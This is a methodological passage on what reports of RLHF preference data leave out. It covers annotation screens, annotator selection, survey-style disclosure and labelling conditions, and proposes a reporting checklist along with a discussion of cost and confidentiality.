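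## What reports on preference data leave out about the interface

Published reports on preference data often leave unclear what question annotators saw on screen and who the annotators were. Without these details, readers can't tell an annotator's mistake from a difference in taste, so agreement figures are hard to interpret. Other researchers also can't rebuild the interface to test a change to it.

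### OpenAI's documents as survey reports

In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) examined how OpenAI has described its alignment work since 2017, using its technical reports, product documentation and system cards (documents that describe a new model and its testing). They also built an interactive visualisation to trace how OpenAI's stated reasons for its designs changed. Their analysis of RLHF concentrates on how developers select and instruct annotators.

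They argue that RLHF is partly survey research, because developers ask people for judgements and combine the answers, and partly content moderation, because those answers determine what a model may say. They find that RLHF falls short of the established standards of survey research on construct validity, population definition, aggregation and interpretation.

A question about which response is less harmful has poor construct validity if annotators have different harms in mind. To define a population, a developer has to say whose views the annotators represent, such as those of the public, the product's users or only the company. Aggregation combines several answers into one label, for example by majority vote. Interpretation concerns what the labels are evidence of. If annotators followed a company's instructions, their choices are weak evidence of what they would have preferred without those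 instructions.

RLHF can also be viewed as content moderation. D'Alonzo and colleagues find that its rules about acceptable output are hard to scrutinise because they are deeply embedded in the systems. They conclude that developers disclose too little for outsiders to assess how well a deployed model handles differing values. Public documents can establish what OpenAI disclosed, but not what it knows or records internally.

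The comparison with surveys also suits some projects better than others. In Coyne's terms, annotators who only extend the designers' judgement do not have to represent any population. But readers can tell that annotators had this role only if the developer says so and publishes the policy the annotators applied.

*Are Preferences the Currency of Democracy?* (2025), an essay from CNTR, a technology research centre at Brown University, describes how a company may screen for annotators whose preferences it finds agreeable and then tell them what words such as "helpful" should mean. The resulting labels may look like public opinion, although the company has shaped them through both selection and instruction. The essay calls both practices "not uncommon" but gives no count, and better disclosure would make one possible.

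Survey researchers have a routine way of reporting such choices. *Hybrid Panels* (2026), a paper on survey methods, has an appendix that follows the disclosure standards of the American Association for Public Opinion Research. Participants had to live in Germany and speak fluent German. Of the 6,032 eligible people invited through the recruitment site Prolific, 1,260 (about 21%) started the survey. The appendix also gives the dates of collection, explains how the researchers looked for bots, and states that they did not weight the data or draw a probability sample. These details help a reader see who might be missing, though they don't prove that the answers are good. A preference dataset could include a similar appendix that also describes the screen.

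### What a released dataset contains

Lambert describes data collection as one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. He writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. He names Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets as the largest recent releases of human preferences for models.

Releasing the labels still helps outsiders study the data. Because Anthropic published its early preference data, *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) could audit the content by hand and with software, and run experiments on how it affected the safety of models. But the responses in a released dataset do not show how the screen displayed the text or what the annotator had to click.

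Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) write in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that RLHF datasets usually contain the prompts, the responses and the label, often with a timestamp. They include annotator identifiers less reliably. They usually lack data on time on task, breaks, workload and the material an annotator saw earlier, as well as detailed records of how the platform assigned tasks.

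Records of annotators' working conditions would be useful because stress or fatigue may change what annotators prefer. Suppose two responses are equally good, and rested annotators choose the warmer one 50% of the time. If strained annotators choose it 70% of the time and supply half of the labels, the overall share is 60%. A reward model fitted to those labels would score the warmer response about 0.4 points higher. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would make the 60% estimate more precise without correcting the bias. Agreement checks might also miss the problem, since annotators who work under the same conditions may shift in the same direction.

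This is a hypothesis, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling rather than preference ranking. If researchers had annotator identifiers, timestamps and session records, they could start to test the hypothesis by comparing each person's choices early and late in a shift.

Stiennon and colleagues published pictures of the two screens they used for Reddit summaries, and Bai and colleagues did the same for their chat interface. Gooding and colleagues point out that neither paper discusses the design much. A reader can copy the layout without learning which alternatives the team tried or why it rejected them.

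Pictures also don't show anything that happens over time. Lambert notes that users may think a reasoning model is less intelligent if it replies too fast. If one response appears instantly and the other arrives word by word, the difference in timing could influence the choice, but a screenshot taken after both have loaded wouldn't show it.

Lack of training may explain some of the omissions. In *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data* (2024), Eckman, Plank and Kreuter write that few AI researchers have learned data collection methods. Inconsistent language is an older problem. A 2020 review by Howcroft and colleagues, cited by Gooding and colleagues, found more than 200 variations in terminology in the guidelines that researchers gave to annotators. When a paper reports only that people judged "quality", readers cannot assume that another paper uses the word in the same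 sense. A common format has a precedent in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), which proposed standards for auditing and disclosure.

### An early dataset, a recent one and the pilot

The accounts of Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit comparisons and Wang and colleagues' HelpSteer3-Preference show how much a reader's interpretation of a dataset can depend on the details published about it.

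| Item | Reddit summaries (2020) | HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Response format | Nine-point confidence scale | Six-point scale with no tie, plus "neither valid" |
| Labels per pair | Usually one | Three to five |
| Selection of annotators | Threshold for speed and agreement with researchers | Strict recruitment through two companies |
| Doubtful labels | Low-confidence labels tested and found worth including | Closest three labels kept, disputed pairs removed |
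| Basis of the agreement figure | Choice of side, without indifferent answers | Weighted kappa after filtering |

The last two rows matter most for anyone comparing agreement, since a reader without them might credit the newer interface with its higher-looking figure.

Annotator training is harder to assess from the outside. Even Wang and colleagues could only guess whether one of their suppliers had taught its annotators to give stronger judgements. A buyer may therefore be unable to report how its annotators learned the task unless it asks the supplier to document this.

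The summary pilot is a stricter test of reporting practice because it studied the interface. Gooding and colleagues show both screens, describe the response formats and the highlighter, and give a kappa for every pair of annotators. They also describe the six annotators in as much detail as could be expected of most papers on preference data, reporting their age ranges, education, command of English and weekly hours spent reading English.

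Another team trying to repeat the study by Gooding and colleagues would have to guess at several details. The paper paraphrases the task instead of quoting the question annotators answered. It calls the annotators specially trained but does not describe the training. It reports that the new interface made text more readable, but readers have to work out the changes from the pictures. It mentions interviews that guided the redesign but no trial versions, and it does not state whether the software shuffled the five summaries.

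The order of the summaries could have affected the main result. If the old screen showed all annotators the same order and the new one shuffled it, a shared habit of favouring the first summary would have raised agreement only on the old screen. Nothing suggests this happened, but one sentence in the paper about the order used on each screen could have ruled it out.

### A short reporting list

A reader needs the details listed below to interpret an agreement figure or rebuild the annotation screen. Something close to each item already appears in at least one published study.

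| What to publish | Reason | Existing example |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshots, with notes on scrolling, formatting and loading | Show how much of each output annotators could see, and when | Gooding and colleagues, for the screenshots |
| The exact question and instructions | "Better" can refer to company policy or personal taste | OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT |
| Response options and the treatment of ties | The same opinions can produce different agreement rates | *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* |
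| How the software ordered the outputs | A shared position bias can look like agreement | Broukhim and colleagues |
| Search tools and model-written hints | A wrong hint can lead everyone to the same error | *Skywork-Reward-V2* |
| Time limits and time per label | Rushed annotators may skim long outputs | CH-Wang and colleagues, for labelling times |
| Selection and training of annotators | Screening can raise agreement on an unchanged screen | *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, for selection |
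| The interface version for each label, including pilots | Lets readers separate labels made on different screens | Kern and colleagues |
| Filtering rules, with agreement before and after | Filtering can raise kappa without better labelling | *HelpSteer2-Preference* |

Complete reporting would allow another team to rebuild an annotation screen, change one part and measure the effect. Researchers could also reanalyse old labels under a common rule for ties, although different datasets would still not be directly comparable.

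Reports need somewhat different details when labels come from ordinary users. Lambert describes how ChatGPT has shown users two answers and asked which they prefer, while image generators such as Midjourney record which of several pictures a user selects. These users receive no training that the developer could describe, so the developer should instead report who saw the request, how many ignored it and whether users had to choose before continuing. Otherwise a reader cannot tell whether the labels come from typical users or from the few who like giving feedback.

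### Cost, confidentiality and changing instructions

Collecting preference data is expensive and hurried. Lambert puts the cost at hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, and treats a six-week contract worth about $500,000 as small. A team may not want extra paperwork, but most items on the list are decisions somebody had to make before labelling began, so the team only has to write them down while it still remembers them.

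Agreement before filtering is the main exception, because it requires more than one label on some pairs. Second labels on 500 randomly chosen pairs would measure agreement with a margin of error of about four percentage points. Even at $10 per label, they would cost $5,000, or 1% of a $500,000 contract.

Confidentiality is a more serious obstacle. Lambert reports that the default terms of data contracts often prohibit the buyer from releasing the results openly. The buyer and the supplier also write the instructions together, and these may contain detailed rules about harmful requests. A developer can try to negotiate permission to release the data before signing, but a small one may lack the leverage, since Lambert describes suppliers as short of capacity and inclined to favour large or famous customers.

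OpenAI released its instructions for InstructGPT, so disclosure is possible. Even partial disclosure would be valuable. A developer that cannot publish its full instructions could publish the question, the response options and the filtering rule, and mark the remaining items as withheld. Readers would then know that instructions existed and might have affected the labels. If the instructions contain sensitive material, the developer could remove the examples of harmful requests and keep the general rules.

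Instructions also change during a project. In Lambert's account, suppliers deliver data in weekly batches, and the buyer uses the early weeks to refine the goals and methods. The buyer expects to discard more of the early batches than of later ones because of quality problems. A single screenshot or set of instructions may therefore describe only part of the final dataset.

Suppose annotators choose the longer response 60% of the time in the first two of six equal batches. The developer then tells them to prefer concise answers, and the share falls to 40% in the remaining four. A reader who sees only the overall figure, about 47%, might conclude that annotators hardly cared about length. Agreement may also look worse than it was, because two people who labelled the same pair in different weeks may have followed different instructions.

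A version number on each label and a dated list of changes would reveal whether labels shifted after the instructions changed. They would not establish that the new instructions caused the shift, because developers prefer to collect labels on outputs from their latest model, and the responses may have become longer or shorter in the same week. To isolate the effect of the instructions, the developer could randomly assign annotators to label the same few hundred pairs under either the old or the new instructions.
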